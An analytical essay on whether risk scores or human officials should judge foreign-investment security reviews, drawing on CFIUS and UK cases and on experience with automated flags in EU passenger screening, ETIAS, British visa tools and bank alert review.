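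Current language models can supply many of the missing facts. A model can read thousands of pages of company filings and local news in several languages and find that one of the buyer's directors used to run a state laboratory, a fact that a deals database would probably have no field for. An agency can run a model on a classified network, so in principle the model could read intelligence reports too. It will still lack whatever nobody wrote down and much of what the buyer has hidden. Human analysts lack these facts too, although an intelligence service can sometimes uncover them.

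Models can also help with interpretation. Given the latest policy statements, a model can explain why a 12% stake matters more than it did two years ago. But the right interpretation is partly a policy choice, and the government may not have made it. Covington reports that when a foreign buyer sought to acquire the only supplier for a defence programme, agencies used to settle the case with a straightforward promise to keep supplying the Pentagon. They still use these promises, but the negotiations can now turn into an argument about whether the whole deal serves "America First" interests. A model that gave a confident answer would be guessing what its own users will decide.

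More information does not give a model the authority to make commitments for a government. A model might predict the Japanese government's reaction to a refusal better than any diplomat, and draft an excellent letter about it. But the Japanese government will want to know whether the United States will keep its word, and only a person who can commit the United States can answer. A government could let software clear deals without a person, and those clearances might bind it, but the officials who set up the software would then have made the commitment in advance, without seeing the deals.

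Bargains between governments already affect how reviewers treat companies. The law firm Pillsbury notes that in 2025 the Treasury worked with the US Trade Representative for the first time to put investment security commitments into trade agreements. According to Covington, a White House strategy published in August 2026 encourages allies to restrict their own companies' investments in adversary countries. CFIUS could then go easier on the allies' investors because of those restrictions. A company could therefore face a lighter review because of something its government did, even if the company itself hadn't changed.

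### A port deal that officials cleared and Congress undid

In late 2005 DP World, a port company that the government of Dubai controls, agreed to buy the British group P&O, which ran terminals at six major American ports. The Department of Homeland Security negotiated a letter of security assurances, and in January 2006 CFIUS cleared the purchase after its initial 30-day review. Members of Congress from both parties objected when the news spread in February. President Bush, who had learned of the deal only after his officials approved it, threatened to veto any bill to stop it. On March 8 a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal anyway. The next day DP World said it would transfer the American terminals to an American owner, and it later sold them to the insurer AIG.

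A score would probably have rated this deal as very risky because the buyer belonged to a foreign state and the target was critical infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, had also recognised the Taliban government in Afghanistan, and two of the September 11 hijackers were Emirati. The evidence in the deal's favour was harder to put in a database. American warships regularly docked in Dubai, and the letter of assurances existed only because officials had bargained for it during the review. No one had complete information. In an assessment that became public in late February, the Coast Guard said that intelligence gaps prevented an overall judgement of the threat, although it also said that the review had resolved its concerns.

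The officials also had to interpret a legal rule. *CFIUS Gone Wild* (McCusker, 2025), a law-journal critique of the committee, describes the Byrd Amendment of 1992, which required a full investigation when a foreign government controlled the buyer and the purchase could affect national security. CFIUS reasoned that because no agency had remaining concerns, the purchase could not affect national security and the rule did not apply. Many members of Congress thought the rule was meant for cases just like this one, in which a state-owned company was buying port terminals.

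The officials may have been right about security, but DP World gave up the terminals, so nobody found out. Their mistake was to handle the case as routine, and a crude flag for state-owned buyers of ports could have prevented it. The flag would have applied whether or not any official was worried, and it could have brought the file to people senior enough to think of warning the President and Congress. Congress drew a similar lesson in 2007, when it required more senior officials to sign off on clearances. A current language model with access to newspapers could probably have predicted the uproar too, but it couldn't have persuaded the committee chairmen beforehand or repaired relations with the Emirates afterwards, when the two governments postponed a round of trade talks.

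The significance of an investor's nationality can also change within a generation. Pillsbury reports that Emirati investors filed 18 notices with CFIUS in 2025. By number of distinct deals, they were among the three most frequent filers, along with Japanese and Canadian investors. A model that had learned about Emirati buyers from the 2006 case would have misjudged most of these investors.

### One steel deal, two presidents

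Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy Pittsburgh-based US Steel. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale, and so did both main candidates in the 2024 presidential election, where Pennsylvania was a crucial state. The agencies on CFIUS could not agree on a recommendation. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, arguing that national security required a domestically owned steel industry. President Trump ordered a new review in April and then allowed the deal on conditions. According to Mondaq's *Foreign Investment Into The United States*, the deal closed on June 18, 2025, after Nippon Steel pledged $11 billion in investments and no layoffs, and gave the government a "golden share" that lets it veto certain company decisions.

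In this case a score would probably have rated the buyer low-risk. Nippon Steel is a private company from a treaty ally whose investors file more short declarations with CFIUS than those of any other country. The officials worried about the target, specifically whether a foreign owner would keep making enough steel in America. A score could include US Steel's share of the country's capacity, but it would not have accounted for the union's influence, the election, or how much Nippon Steel would concede under pressure.

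Between January and June the President and the terms changed, but the buyer, the target and the basic facts about American steelmaking hardly did, so the deal's risk score would have been roughly the same in both months. National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* notes that the committee adopted a mitigation agreement, after a completely new review, for a deal that a President had already prohibited. The case would therefore also be awkward to use in training a model on past decisions, because the same purchase would be correctly labelled both "blocked" and "allowed with conditions".

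The human process secured promises that no score could have, but that doesn't show that it worked. Although a deal can reasonably be unacceptable without conditions and acceptable with them, Nippon Steel had reportedly offered the government a veto over cuts in steelmaking capacity before Biden's decision, so the difference in terms doesn't fully explain the difference in outcome. McCusker complains that the government published very little about why the takeover threatened security, while plenty of published evidence showed the political advantage in blocking it. The later pledges on jobs and investment raise a similar doubt, since they look at least as much like industrial policy as like protection against a foreign threat. The officials and politicians used judgement that a score leaves out, but outsiders still can't tell how much of it concerned national security.

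### A chip factory in Wales

In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, took full control of Newport Wafer Fab, Britain's largest semiconductor plant. The British government at first decided not to intervene, but the Prime Minister then asked his national security adviser to look at the purchase. A new screening law, the National Security and Investment Act, took effect in January 2022 and let ministers reopen deals that had closed before then. They called in the Newport deal that May, and in November they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company, leaving it with no more than the 14% it had held before the takeover. Nexperia eventually sold the plant to Vishay, an American firm, for $177 million.

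Ownership tracing would have found Wingtech in minutes, and any sensible filter would have flagged a Chinese-owned buyer of a chip factory. That flag would have been useful but not decisive, because ministers knew about Wingtech both when they left the deal alone and when they undid it. The factory mostly made fairly simple silicon chips, many of them for cars, but the government's published order was based on what might happen later. Nexperia might bring back work on compound semiconductors, which are made from more than one element and have military uses. The site might also give Nexperia access to the expertise of a cluster of related firms in South Wales, and Nexperia's presence might keep the cluster out of future projects relevant to national security.

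These are interpretations of the factory's position and guesses about its future. A good language model could have listed them in 2021 if someone had asked it about the neighbouring firms. But ministers could not have relied on it to decide how much weight each deserved, and their own view of that apparently changed as chips became scarcer and relations with China got worse. It is difficult to judge whether ministers did better than a score would have. They considered something more important than the current product line, but they took more than a year to act, during which Nexperia ran the plant and its staff didn't know who their employer would be. An official who had called for closer review in 2021 because of a simple flag might have reduced that delay and uncertainty. Part of the delay was due to Parliament, though, because the old law gave ministers narrower powers.

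The Nexperia case also raised the question of whether to accept retaliation. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions because it feared that know-how and production would leave Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of basic chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November after talks with Beijing. Software could have estimated the shortage beforehand, and perhaps should have, but whether to expose European car workers to it was a decision for a minister, who would have to defend it in parliament.

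Britain's idea of what it needs to protect is still changing. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a government that wants both more protection and more foreign money. The government has agreed to extend mandatory notification to the water sector and to list semiconductors separately. British politicians have also worried more about depending on American technology since President Trump's re-election. A cloud contract with an American firm could start to look risky even if neither the contract nor the firm had changed.

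### When diplomacy changes which deals get reviewed

The US-China Board of Investment is a recent example of diplomacy affecting the screening process before any particular deal exists. In February 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Encourages Foreign Investment While Protecting National Security* (2025) singled out China as a foreign adversary whose investments could threaten the country. Fifteen months later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two presidents had created the board for their governments to discuss investment. Chinese investment in the United States had fallen from $56 billion in 2016 to less than $4 billion in 2025, according to Semafor's *Wall Street awaits word on 'Board of Investment'*, and both countries wanted more of it.

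American officials have disagreed in public about what the board is for. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the board was meant to ensure that "non-strategic, non-sensitive" Chinese investments "don't get referred" to CFIUS. A month earlier, Jamieson Greer, the administration's top trade official, had told Semafor that the board "isn't about CFIUS". Debevoise reports that, after the announcement, Greer said the government would keep considering Chinese investment case by case. In November, Bessent said the board would offer "increased predictability for Chinese companies", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

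It isn't clear how Bessent's version would work. Presumably officials would tell certain Chinese buyers they don't need to file, or tell the Treasury's search team to leave those deals alone. Neither step would give the buyer a safe harbor unless the rules changed, and Debevoise knew of no such change in July. A later administration could therefore reopen a deal that this one had welcomed.

If the search team used a score that gave extra weight to Chinese ownership, the software would keep flagging deals that the board had agreed to leave alone. It would detect Chinese owners as well as before, but more of its flags would be useless because a diplomatic agreement had changed which deals officials wanted to see. The team could exempt the agreed sectors, but a buyer with something to hide could then describe its purchase to fit the exemption.

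Writing the exemption would also require a definition of "non-sensitive", which the governments may prefer to avoid. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the result of the May summit a "mutually useful ambiguity". Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine, so both could claim stability without meaning the same thing by it. Diplomats often leave a phrase vague because a precise one would end the negotiation. Software needs a cut-off, and a programmer who picks one may have settled a question that the negotiators left open on purpose. Officials who apply a vague phrase also have to decide what it means eventually, but they can do so one deal at a time and change course if Beijing objects.

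### Rethinking a rule before applying it

*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) explains in general terms why software handles odd cases badly. It starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1969 argument that the police officers, teachers and judges who deal with the public effectively make policy. If officers never ticket drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the real limit is higher than the posted one. These officials decide how a general rule applies to the person in front of them, and an algorithm that makes decisions about people has to do the same.

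The difference, they argue, is in the order of events. An official can notice that a case is strange, think about what the rule is for, adjust their understanding of it, and then decide. A trained model's boundary between "yes" and "no" is set before the case arrives. It classifies the case, often with high confidence, and can improve only if someone reports the mistake and retrains it. Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008, the company made an exception for breastfeeding, and its moderators then had to work out whether the exception applied if the baby wasn't feeding or the child was older. They debated what each answer would imply before choosing one. The automatic detector that took over some of this work classified new photographs by their similarity to old ones.

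More data doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because unusual cases are often unusual combinations of characteristics. Each added characteristic makes a combination rarer, and a dataset ten times as large might contain only one more example of it. Investment deals fit this description well, since there are probably few precedents for an investment by a state-owned port company from a friendly country with a difficult recent history.

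Alkhatib and Bernstein's claim that the most advanced AI systems could not reflect on the purpose of their task is out of date. Before recommending anything, a current language model can point out that the usual rule fits a deal badly and suggest what the rule was meant to prevent. Their account still holds for fixed rules, weighted checklists and trained statistical models, which produce most of the risk scores that agencies have described. CBP's cargo rules, for instance, add points for a missing address however good the explanation is, and an officer has to notice the explanation afterwards.

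When an official makes an exception, colleagues hear about it, the next applicant cites it, and it slowly becomes policy. Even a language model's reasoning about one deal does not affect the next unless somebody records it and decides that it should. An agency may not want its software to revise policy case by case anyway, because ministers and legislators can hold officials to account for an unwise exception but might not notice thousands of small adjustments inside a model.

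Rethinking a rule can also go wrong. In the DP World case, officials did what Alkhatib and Bernstein admire. They considered the purpose of the investigation rule, decided that this buyer did not raise the problem it was meant to address, and went ahead, but a rigid rule would have served them better.

Alkhatib and Bernstein also suggest showing people the past cases that a model considers most similar to theirs, so that they can dispute the resemblance. CFIUS could not show investors each other's files because of confidentiality, but it could show them to its own reviewers. With so few serious cases on record, even the closest match would often be quite different, which would at least alert a reviewer that the score was based on little relevant data.

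### The case against leaving it to officials

Discretion lets officials handle unusual cases sensibly, but also treat similar cases differently for bad reasons. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge this, mentioning that judges might dismiss cases against white defendants more readily, and that women ask for exceptions less often than men, so officials who grant exceptions only on request may unintentionally favour men.

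McCusker makes the argument against CFIUS in particular. Congress left "national security" undefined so that the committee could read it broadly. The committee rarely explains its decisions to the companies or the public, and courts have little power to correct them. The President's decisions are public, but few deals reach the President. In 2023 parties withdrew 57 of 233 notices and abandoned 14 of those deals, some for commercial reasons and others because they could not agree on conditions with CFIUS. The committee can therefore end a deal without anyone announcing a decision. McCusker is arguing for reform and naturally picks the worst examples, but the basic complaint about secrecy is hard to dispute.

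Recent practice strengthens the complaint. Covington says that senior officials' late challenges to staff have sometimes led CFIUS to ask parties to withdraw and refile, even when a deal had seemed on track for approval. Such a challenge may reflect the contextual judgement that a score lacks, if the official knows something about an alliance or a negotiation that the staff do not. It may also reflect a political preference, or a busy person's first reaction to a complicated file. The investor receives the same request to refile in each case, and cannot tell from it which reason applied.

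The Justice Department's figures show how much outcomes can depend on who is in charge. In fiscal 2025 it imposed conditions in 14% of the cases it led, which Covington says is less than half its average over the previous five years, though the number of cases was similar. Covington attributes the fall partly to the priorities of the department's new leaders, who are less concerned about personal data when no party has close ties to China, and perhaps to a separate data security programme that now covers some of the same risks. Elected governments are entitled to change priorities, but two similar buyers a few years apart could have received very different terms, and neither could have found out.

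Arguments for human judgement also tend to assume that the humans are experienced. Covington describes heavy turnover among career staff across the government, and says that the remaining senior staff divide their time among half a dozen other security programmes. As a result, the conditions proposed to companies are less well developed. If the person who remembers how the last three Emirati port deals went has left, a reviewer may have less context than a language model with access to the old files.

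The British figures partly support leaving these decisions to officials' discretion. According to RUSI, officials called in 4.4%, 4.5% and 4.4% of the deals they reviewed in three successive years, while the annual number of reviews rose from 847 to 1,220. The commentary's description of the system as "cases, not countries" also has some support. Of the deals called in during 2025–26, 52% had a buyer with British links and 30% had one with Chinese links, though a deal can count under several countries. A filter that looked only for foreign adversaries would have missed many of the deals with British links. But officials could call in the same share of deals each year and still choose the wrong ones, so the steady rate does not show that their decisions were fair.

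A common score would help auditors check whether officials treat buyers from different countries consistently. Suppose an agency scores every deal by the same method, and 40 deals receive the same middling score. Half of the buyers come from one allied country and half from another. If officials impose conditions on 12 deals from the first country and 4 from the second, an auditor can ask them to explain the difference. They may have a good reason, such as intelligence that the score did not include. Without a common score, they could say that every deal was unique, and nobody could easily contradict them. McCusker thinks that Chinese investors might argue in court that CFIUS discriminated against them by national origin. This sort of comparison would be relevant evidence, though the one company to have tried that argument lost.

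The comparison can miss unfairness in the grade itself. If the method adds points for a buyer's nationality, two buyers who differ only in nationality will receive different grades, and an auditor who compares only deals with equal grades won't notice. To detect unequal treatment, an agency would need to calculate the grade with and without nationality and compare the results.

A separate grade would also make diplomatic decisions easier to recognise. CFIUS is allowed to consider only national security, so an official who wants to please an ally or win a concession has a reason to describe the threat as smaller or larger than the staff believe it is. If the staff have already graded threat, vulnerability and consequence, the official can still decide differently, but changing the grades to match that decision would leave a record. The record would be inconvenient for negotiators, who sometimes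 need to act without explaining themselves, and it could embarrass the government if it leaked to the other side.

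## What has happened where borders, visas and payments are already scored?

Outsiders can't see how CFIUS staff would treat a grade, but European police units, British visa officers and bank analysts have worked with automated flags for years. The public record is uneven. The European Commission has counted how many flags reviewers discard, but most of what outsiders know about the British tools comes from lawsuits and freedom of information requests.

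### Air passengers in the European Union

A 2016 EU law requires airlines to send the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to national offices called Passenger Information Units. These offices receive the records one or two days before departure. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanied the first official review of the law, a record can include the itinerary, travel agent, payment method, seat and baggage. Airlines collect this information to sell tickets, so nobody has verified it.

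Software compares each passenger's record with police databases of wanted people and objects. It also applies "pre-determined criteria", which are combinations of warning signs that the unit has written down. These signs include a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip. A match flags the passenger, whether or not the software also calculates a number. Staff must then confirm or discard the match by hand before anyone acts on it, for instance by stopping the passenger for extra checks.

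| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Left after manual review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Removed by reviewers | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of flags removed | 84% | 81% |

Of all passengers in 2019, the software flagged 0.59% and staff passed on 0.11% to the police and other authorities, according to the Commission. The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. Reviewers therefore removed about four in every five flags.

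Flags per passenger more than doubled between the two years, but the share that staff removed fell by only about three points, most of which could be rounding. This is good evidence that staff were not simply approving whatever the software flagged, since the share should have dropped sharply if the extra work had pushed them into rubber-stamping. The units may have hired more reviewers, so the figures don't show how much work each reviewer could handle.

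The removal rate is weaker evidence of how well reviewers judge. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who has the same name as someone on a watchlist. A reviewer can often settle that by comparing dates of birth or passport details. If the flag came from an odd route or a last-minute cash booking, the records may not settle it, and the reviewer has to decide how suspicious the pattern is. The Commission did not publish separate removal rates for the two kinds of flag, so if most flags were name matches, the 81% may mainly reflect how many people share a name.

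Some of the discarded flags were accurate. The law covers only terrorism and serious crime, and some countries tell their units not to forward matches for lesser offences. A reviewer in one of those countries would discard an accurate match with someone wanted for a minor crime. The share of flags that reviewers remove is therefore different from the share that are false positives.

The Commission also doesn't report how many of the 1,100 passengers per million who remained after review turned out to be of real concern, or how many dangerous people were among the 994,100 whom the software did not flag. Instead, it offers case studies supplied by national authorities, all of them successes. In one, the criteria flagged a passenger as possibly heading for a terrorist training camp. Analysts examined the person's travel history and found many earlier trips to the same place, with attempts to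 hide the destination. The authorities later confirmed a link to a violent extremist group. In this case the process worked as it should, because analysts treated the flag as a reason to look and found the evidence themselves, but a handful of chosen cases can't show how often that happens.

People also govern the criteria. Units test new criteria on old passenger data and revise them as smugglers change their routes, and in many countries a data protection officer helps check that they are proportionate. The law bans criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and several other characteristics, but not nationality. The Commission found that four countries had failed to write this ban correctly into national law. The EU's highest court narrowed the whole scheme in 2022, and the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU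 judgment* (2025) covers how governments should comply.

The American counterpart is the Automated Targeting System, whose cargo scores GAO audited. According to CBP's privacy documents, the system compares passengers with watchlists and patterns of suspicious activity but does not add up a score for each person. CBP does not appear to publish how often reviewers remove the resulting flags, so the European figures are the better guide to how reviewers handle them.

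### A travel permit that software can grant but not refuse

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will extend automated checks to people who can visit most of Europe without a visa, such as Americans and Canadians. They will fill in an online form and pay €20 for a permit that lasts up to three years. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* reports that most applicants should get an answer within minutes, but that files needing a manual check may take longer.

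Under the 2018 EU regulation that created ETIAS, software compares each application with European security and migration databases, a special watchlist and a set of screening rules. If nothing matches, the system issues the permit without any official seeing the application. If something matches, staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, have up to 12 hours from receiving the application to check whether the match is genuine. If it isn't, the system issues the permit. If it is, or if they can't tell, the application goes to an office in one of the member countries, which normally has 96 hours to decide, or longer if it asks for documents or an interview. The office must assess each applicant individually and may not decide automatically because a screening rule matched. Refused applicants can appeal.

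Software can therefore approve an applicant without human review, but a person must decide any refusal. This means that nobody examines a dangerous applicant who matches no rule until they reach a border guard. The designers presumably accepted this because they would otherwise have needed enough officials to read every form, and because these visitors previously needed no permit.

The screening rules deserve the most suspicion. They combine an applicant's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and type of job, none of which describes anything the applicant has done. Frontex staff choose which combinations count as risky, partly from statistics about which groups of travellers overstay. Those statistics are reasonable to use, since the rules are supposed to predict overstaying. But the regulation also lets staff use abnormal rates of refused permits, which will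 partly result from the rules themselves. If officials refuse more applicants from a group because a rule sends that group to them, the refusals can become evidence for keeping the rule. The regulation tries to limit the damage by forbidding rules based solely on sex or age, banning the use of ethnic origin, and creating a board to advise on fundamental rights.

No one knows yet whether any of this works, because ETIAS has not started. The EU first planned to launch it in November 2023, and more recently in the last quarter of 2026. In August 2026 the EU was postponing the launch again, according to Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll out of the ETIAS travel permit* (2026), and The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (2026) noted that the official website had dropped the date. The main reason, according to Corry's *ETIAS launch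 delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026), is that the EU wants its new Entry/Exit System, which registers foreign visitors as they come and go, to be stable first. That system went live in April 2026 with software faults and long queues. According to Narcity, Poland reportedly expects ETIAS to begin between April and June 2027, but the EU has confirmed no date. In early December, Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Reise-App* (2026) still described ETIAS as not yet introduced.

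The order affects accuracy as well as queues. The Entry/Exit System will supply the overstay statistics used in the screening rules. If it misses a departure, a visitor who left on time will appear to have overstayed, and enough of these errors at one busy airport could make a whole nationality look risky.

### How British visa refusals fed the visa grades

Lawyers argued that a British visa tool had the kind of feedback loop that ETIAS could in theory develop. From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to grade every entry visa application red, amber or green. SCL's *Home Office to change visa streaming algorithm* reports that the grade played a major role in the outcome, and that countries with mostly non-white populations were more likely to get a red grade. The Home Office admitted keeping a list of countries it considered riskier but would not name them, according to Computer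 Weekly (2020).

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaigning charity, challenged the tool in court. It said that officials scrutinised applicants with "suspect" nationalities more intensively and sceptically, so they waited longer and were much more likely to be refused. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the charity's own barristers, describes a feedback loop in which nationalities on the suspect list had more rejections, which the Home Office then used to justify keeping them on the list.

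An invented example shows how easily a feedback loop can start. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally honest, and officials refuse 20% of the people they examine closely and 8% of those they examine quickly. The department lists any country whose refusal rate exceeds 15%, and officials examine applicants from listed countries closely and all others quickly. The first country is already on the list, perhaps because of one bad year long ago, so officials refuse 20% of its applicants and it stays on. Officials refuse only 8% of applicants from the second country, which stays off the list, and each year's statistics appear to confirm that the list is right.

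The officials in this example don't have to be prejudiced, because anyone who reads a file more closely will find more missing bank statements. The error is to treat refusals as a measure of the applicants when they partly depend on how closely officials read the files. The department could discover this by examining a random sample from both countries in the same way, since the two refusal rates would then be about equal. This test would require some extra work and carry some risk.

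Adding a human reviewer doesn't break a loop like this. Officials made every visa refusal, and those refusals were the data that kept the streaming tool's grades in place. The loop would have faded if officials had ignored the colour grades and judged every application by the same standard. But the barristers say that the Home Office encouraged officials to rely on the tool when deciding, and that this promoted confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The government's borders inspector had warned in 2017 that the tool could in practice end up determining decisions.

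The case never reached a hearing, so no judge decided whether the tool was discriminatory or irrational. On August 3, 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign", according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The suspension took effect four days later, and the department promised a new process by the end of October that would take unconscious bias into account. The most detailed public description of the tool's effects comes from the side that was suing. The mechanism it describes is convincing on its own terms, but the number of people who lost a visa because of it remains unknown.

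Something similar seems to have happened in the Netherlands. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had been profiling applicants for short-stay visas since 2015, using characteristics including nationality, sex and age. Applicants with high scores faced more intensive checks. They also reported that the ministry's data protection officer had advised it to stop using nationality and sex. The reporting is based on leaked and released documents and is not an official evaluation, but it suggests that Britain was not alone in using this kind of design. Visa offices have a lot of data on nationality and past refusals but very little on what refused applicants would have done, which could explain why two ministries arrived at the same idea.

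### A tool that makes disagreement more work

The Home Office also has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people already in the country for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool, and its *Automating the hostile environment* says that the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the scheme for EU citizens who settled before Brexit. The tool's data can include a person's health, time in detention and movements recorded by a GPS ankle tag.

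An official reviews each recommendation. According to the documents that Privacy International obtained, officials must write an explanation only when they reject one. A rejected recommendation also stays open to change for longer than an accepted one. The group argues that these differences push officials with heavy caseloads towards accepting recommendations.

Their account rests on internal documents, which makes it fairly reliable about how the tool works, though other people have seen only parts of them. It contains no figures on how often officials reject recommendations, so the effect on their behaviour is an inference, though a plausible one. If an official handles 60 recommendations a day and each rejection takes five minutes to explain, rejecting a fifth of them adds an hour of writing that accepting them would not. That gives an official who is behind on a target a reason to accept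 more of them.

Asking for reasons when a person departs from a recommendation is normal. CBP also wanted articulable reasons from officers who waived the examination of a high-risk container. These explanations can help whoever governs the system see where it goes wrong. But an agency that collects reasons only for disagreement doesn't learn why people agree, and cannot distinguish an official who studied the file from one who just clicked "accept". The unequal burden in the cargo case at least favoured caution about a threat to the public, whereas in IPIC it favours action against an individual who may not know that the tool exists.

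The time limits also give officials who wrongly reject a recommendation longer to correct the mistake than those who wrongly accept one, even though a wrong acceptance could lead to someone being removed from the country. There may be a practical reason, such as another team acting on accepted cases at once, but that would be a reason to take more care before accepting.

The Home Office has refused to list the decisions for which IPIC gives recommendations, saying migrants would "game" the system with false information. Privacy International answers that nobody could game a tool by knowing what kinds of decision it covers. This seems right, although publishing the exact rules might let people do so. In a dispute over the same documents, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, agreed that the department could keep the redacted passages secret to protect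 immigration controls. Privacy International complained to the ICO about the tool itself in August 2025.

IPIC came up again in an October 2026 report by the Open Rights Group. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises a Guardian story. That reply can be true without answering the complaint, because although an official makes every decision, one of the two available decisions takes longer.

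### Flags that come back after someone corrects them

A reviewer can be right and still change very little. In November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a system that holds watchlist information for border checks. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes what happened after Helios replaced an older system on October 2, 2024.

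Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes as they arose. Helios draws on records that belong to other bodies, so border staff could not correct them and had to ask those bodies to do it. The Home Office had not set up a proper way to ask. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their error reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. According to the regulator, a temporary reporting system began on October 25, 2025, more than a year after Helios launched. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

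The ICO found that bad records led officers to wrongly detain people for additional checks. An officer who realises that a traveller is the wrong person can wave them through, but that corrects the decision for only one trip. Unless someone also corrects the record, the traveller will be flagged again on the next trip and will need another officer to notice the mistake. The 5,000 removals suggest that front-line staff knew about many errors and reported them once they had a way to do so. A department that looked only at how often officers overrode flags might have concluded that human review was working well.

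### Alerts at banks

Banks look for some of the same people that investment reviewers worry about, such as businessmen who hide assets for a sanctioned government. Banks run two kinds of automated check, and the people who review the results face a different problem with each.

Sanctions screening matches customers and both parties to a payment against watchlists. The matching has to be approximate because one Arabic or Russian name can have half a dozen spellings in English. An alert usually holds up the payment while an analyst compares birth dates, addresses and passport numbers with the list entry. If the details clearly differ, the analyst closes the alert with a short note. If the analyst can't tell, a more senior colleague takes over, and if the match is real, the bank blocks the payment or freezes the account and tells the government. Many banks also keep a list of customers they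 have already cleared, so that the same false match doesn't recur. This solves the problem Helios had, but the bank has to recheck those customers whenever the official list changes, or it may ignore one who has since become a real match.

Banks monitor for money laundering by looking at customers' conduct instead, usually after the payment has gone through. A typical rule flags repeated cash deposits just below the amount that a bank must report, or money that leaves an account as soon as it arrives. An analyst then reads the customer's history and decides whether to send the authorities a report of suspicious activity. The analyst can't settle the question by checking a fact such as a birth date, because a restaurant and a drug dealer can both deposit a lot of cash. The bank seldom learns what the police concluded from its report, so a model trained on analysts' past reports would repeat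 their mistakes, as would one trained on CFIUS's past decisions.

Vendors often say that 95% or more of alerts are false, usually without explaining how they counted. A case that American authorities brought against U.S. Bank in 2018 provides firmer numbers. The bank had capped the number of alerts according to how many staff it had to review them. When its own tests of transactions below the cut-off kept finding suspicious ones, it stopped testing. It later rechecked past transactions with better settings, which generated 24,179 more alerts and led it to file 2,121 reports of suspicious activity, or about one for every eleven alerts. That is one bank's catch-up exercise and may not be typical, and a report records only a suspicion. Still, it shows that screening can produce many false alerts and miss many cases worth reporting at the same time.

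The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found a simpler fault at Starling, an online bank, which it fined £29 million in 2024. Since 2017 the bank's software had checked customers against only a fraction of the full sanctions list. Analysts at either bank could have handled every alert perfectly without fixing the problem, because the software never raised alerts for the missing cases.

### What carries over to investment review

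Some of this experience hardly applies to deals that investors file, because there are far fewer of them than air passengers. If software flagged 0.59% of the 347 filings that CFIUS received for 2025, the same share as for European air passengers in 2019, it would flag two. CFIUS staff can read every filing and have weeks to do it. They can also question the buyer's lawyers, whereas a passenger never gets to explain an odd route to the unit that flagged it. A mistaken flag on a filed deal is therefore more likely to be corrected, though an extra investigation can delay the investor by months, much longer than a missed connection delays a passenger.

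Searching for deals that nobody filed is much more like screening at a border, with thousands of candidates and few real threats. Of the 90 potential cases that CFIUS investigated in 2025, at most 11 led to a filing, so its staff dropped at least 79, or 88%. That is close to the share of passenger flags that European reviewers remove. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and nobody has published how many of the 79 were harmless. But the figure suggests that these analysts are already used to discarding leads and would not have to learn to do so if a score supplied more. A bigger danger is that the number of leads would come to depend on how many the office can handle, as it did at U.S. Bank.

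Reviewers at borders and banks are probably best at catching mistaken identity, since they can check it against a document. In investment review, an analyst can similarly check ownership against company registers. Money laundering alerts are a better comparison for the harder question of what a buyer intends, which reviewers can't settle with any document.

The objection to the British visa tool was that it treated people as suspect because of their nationality, when what mattered was whether they would obey the rules. In investment review, however, the buyer's government may itself be the threat, so CFIUS has to consider which state controls a company. That does not justify using a manager's birthplace or surname as a substitute for state control. A model could easily do this if it had learned from files in which certain birthplaces or surnames usually went together with control by a particular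 state.

Nationality can also start a feedback loop in investment review, where it would be much harder to detect. In the earlier example of two invented countries, close scrutiny led to refusals in 20% of cases and light scrutiny in 8%. A visa office with 10,000 applicants from each country would see 2,000 refusals against 800 and could run an experiment to find out why. If each country produced only 15 deals a year, the expected refusals would be 3 and about 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CFIUS might need a decade of records to notice the gap, and by then its policies would have changed several times. It also couldn't responsibly approve a random sample of worrying deals to see what happened, though it could fully review a random sample of apparently safe ones.

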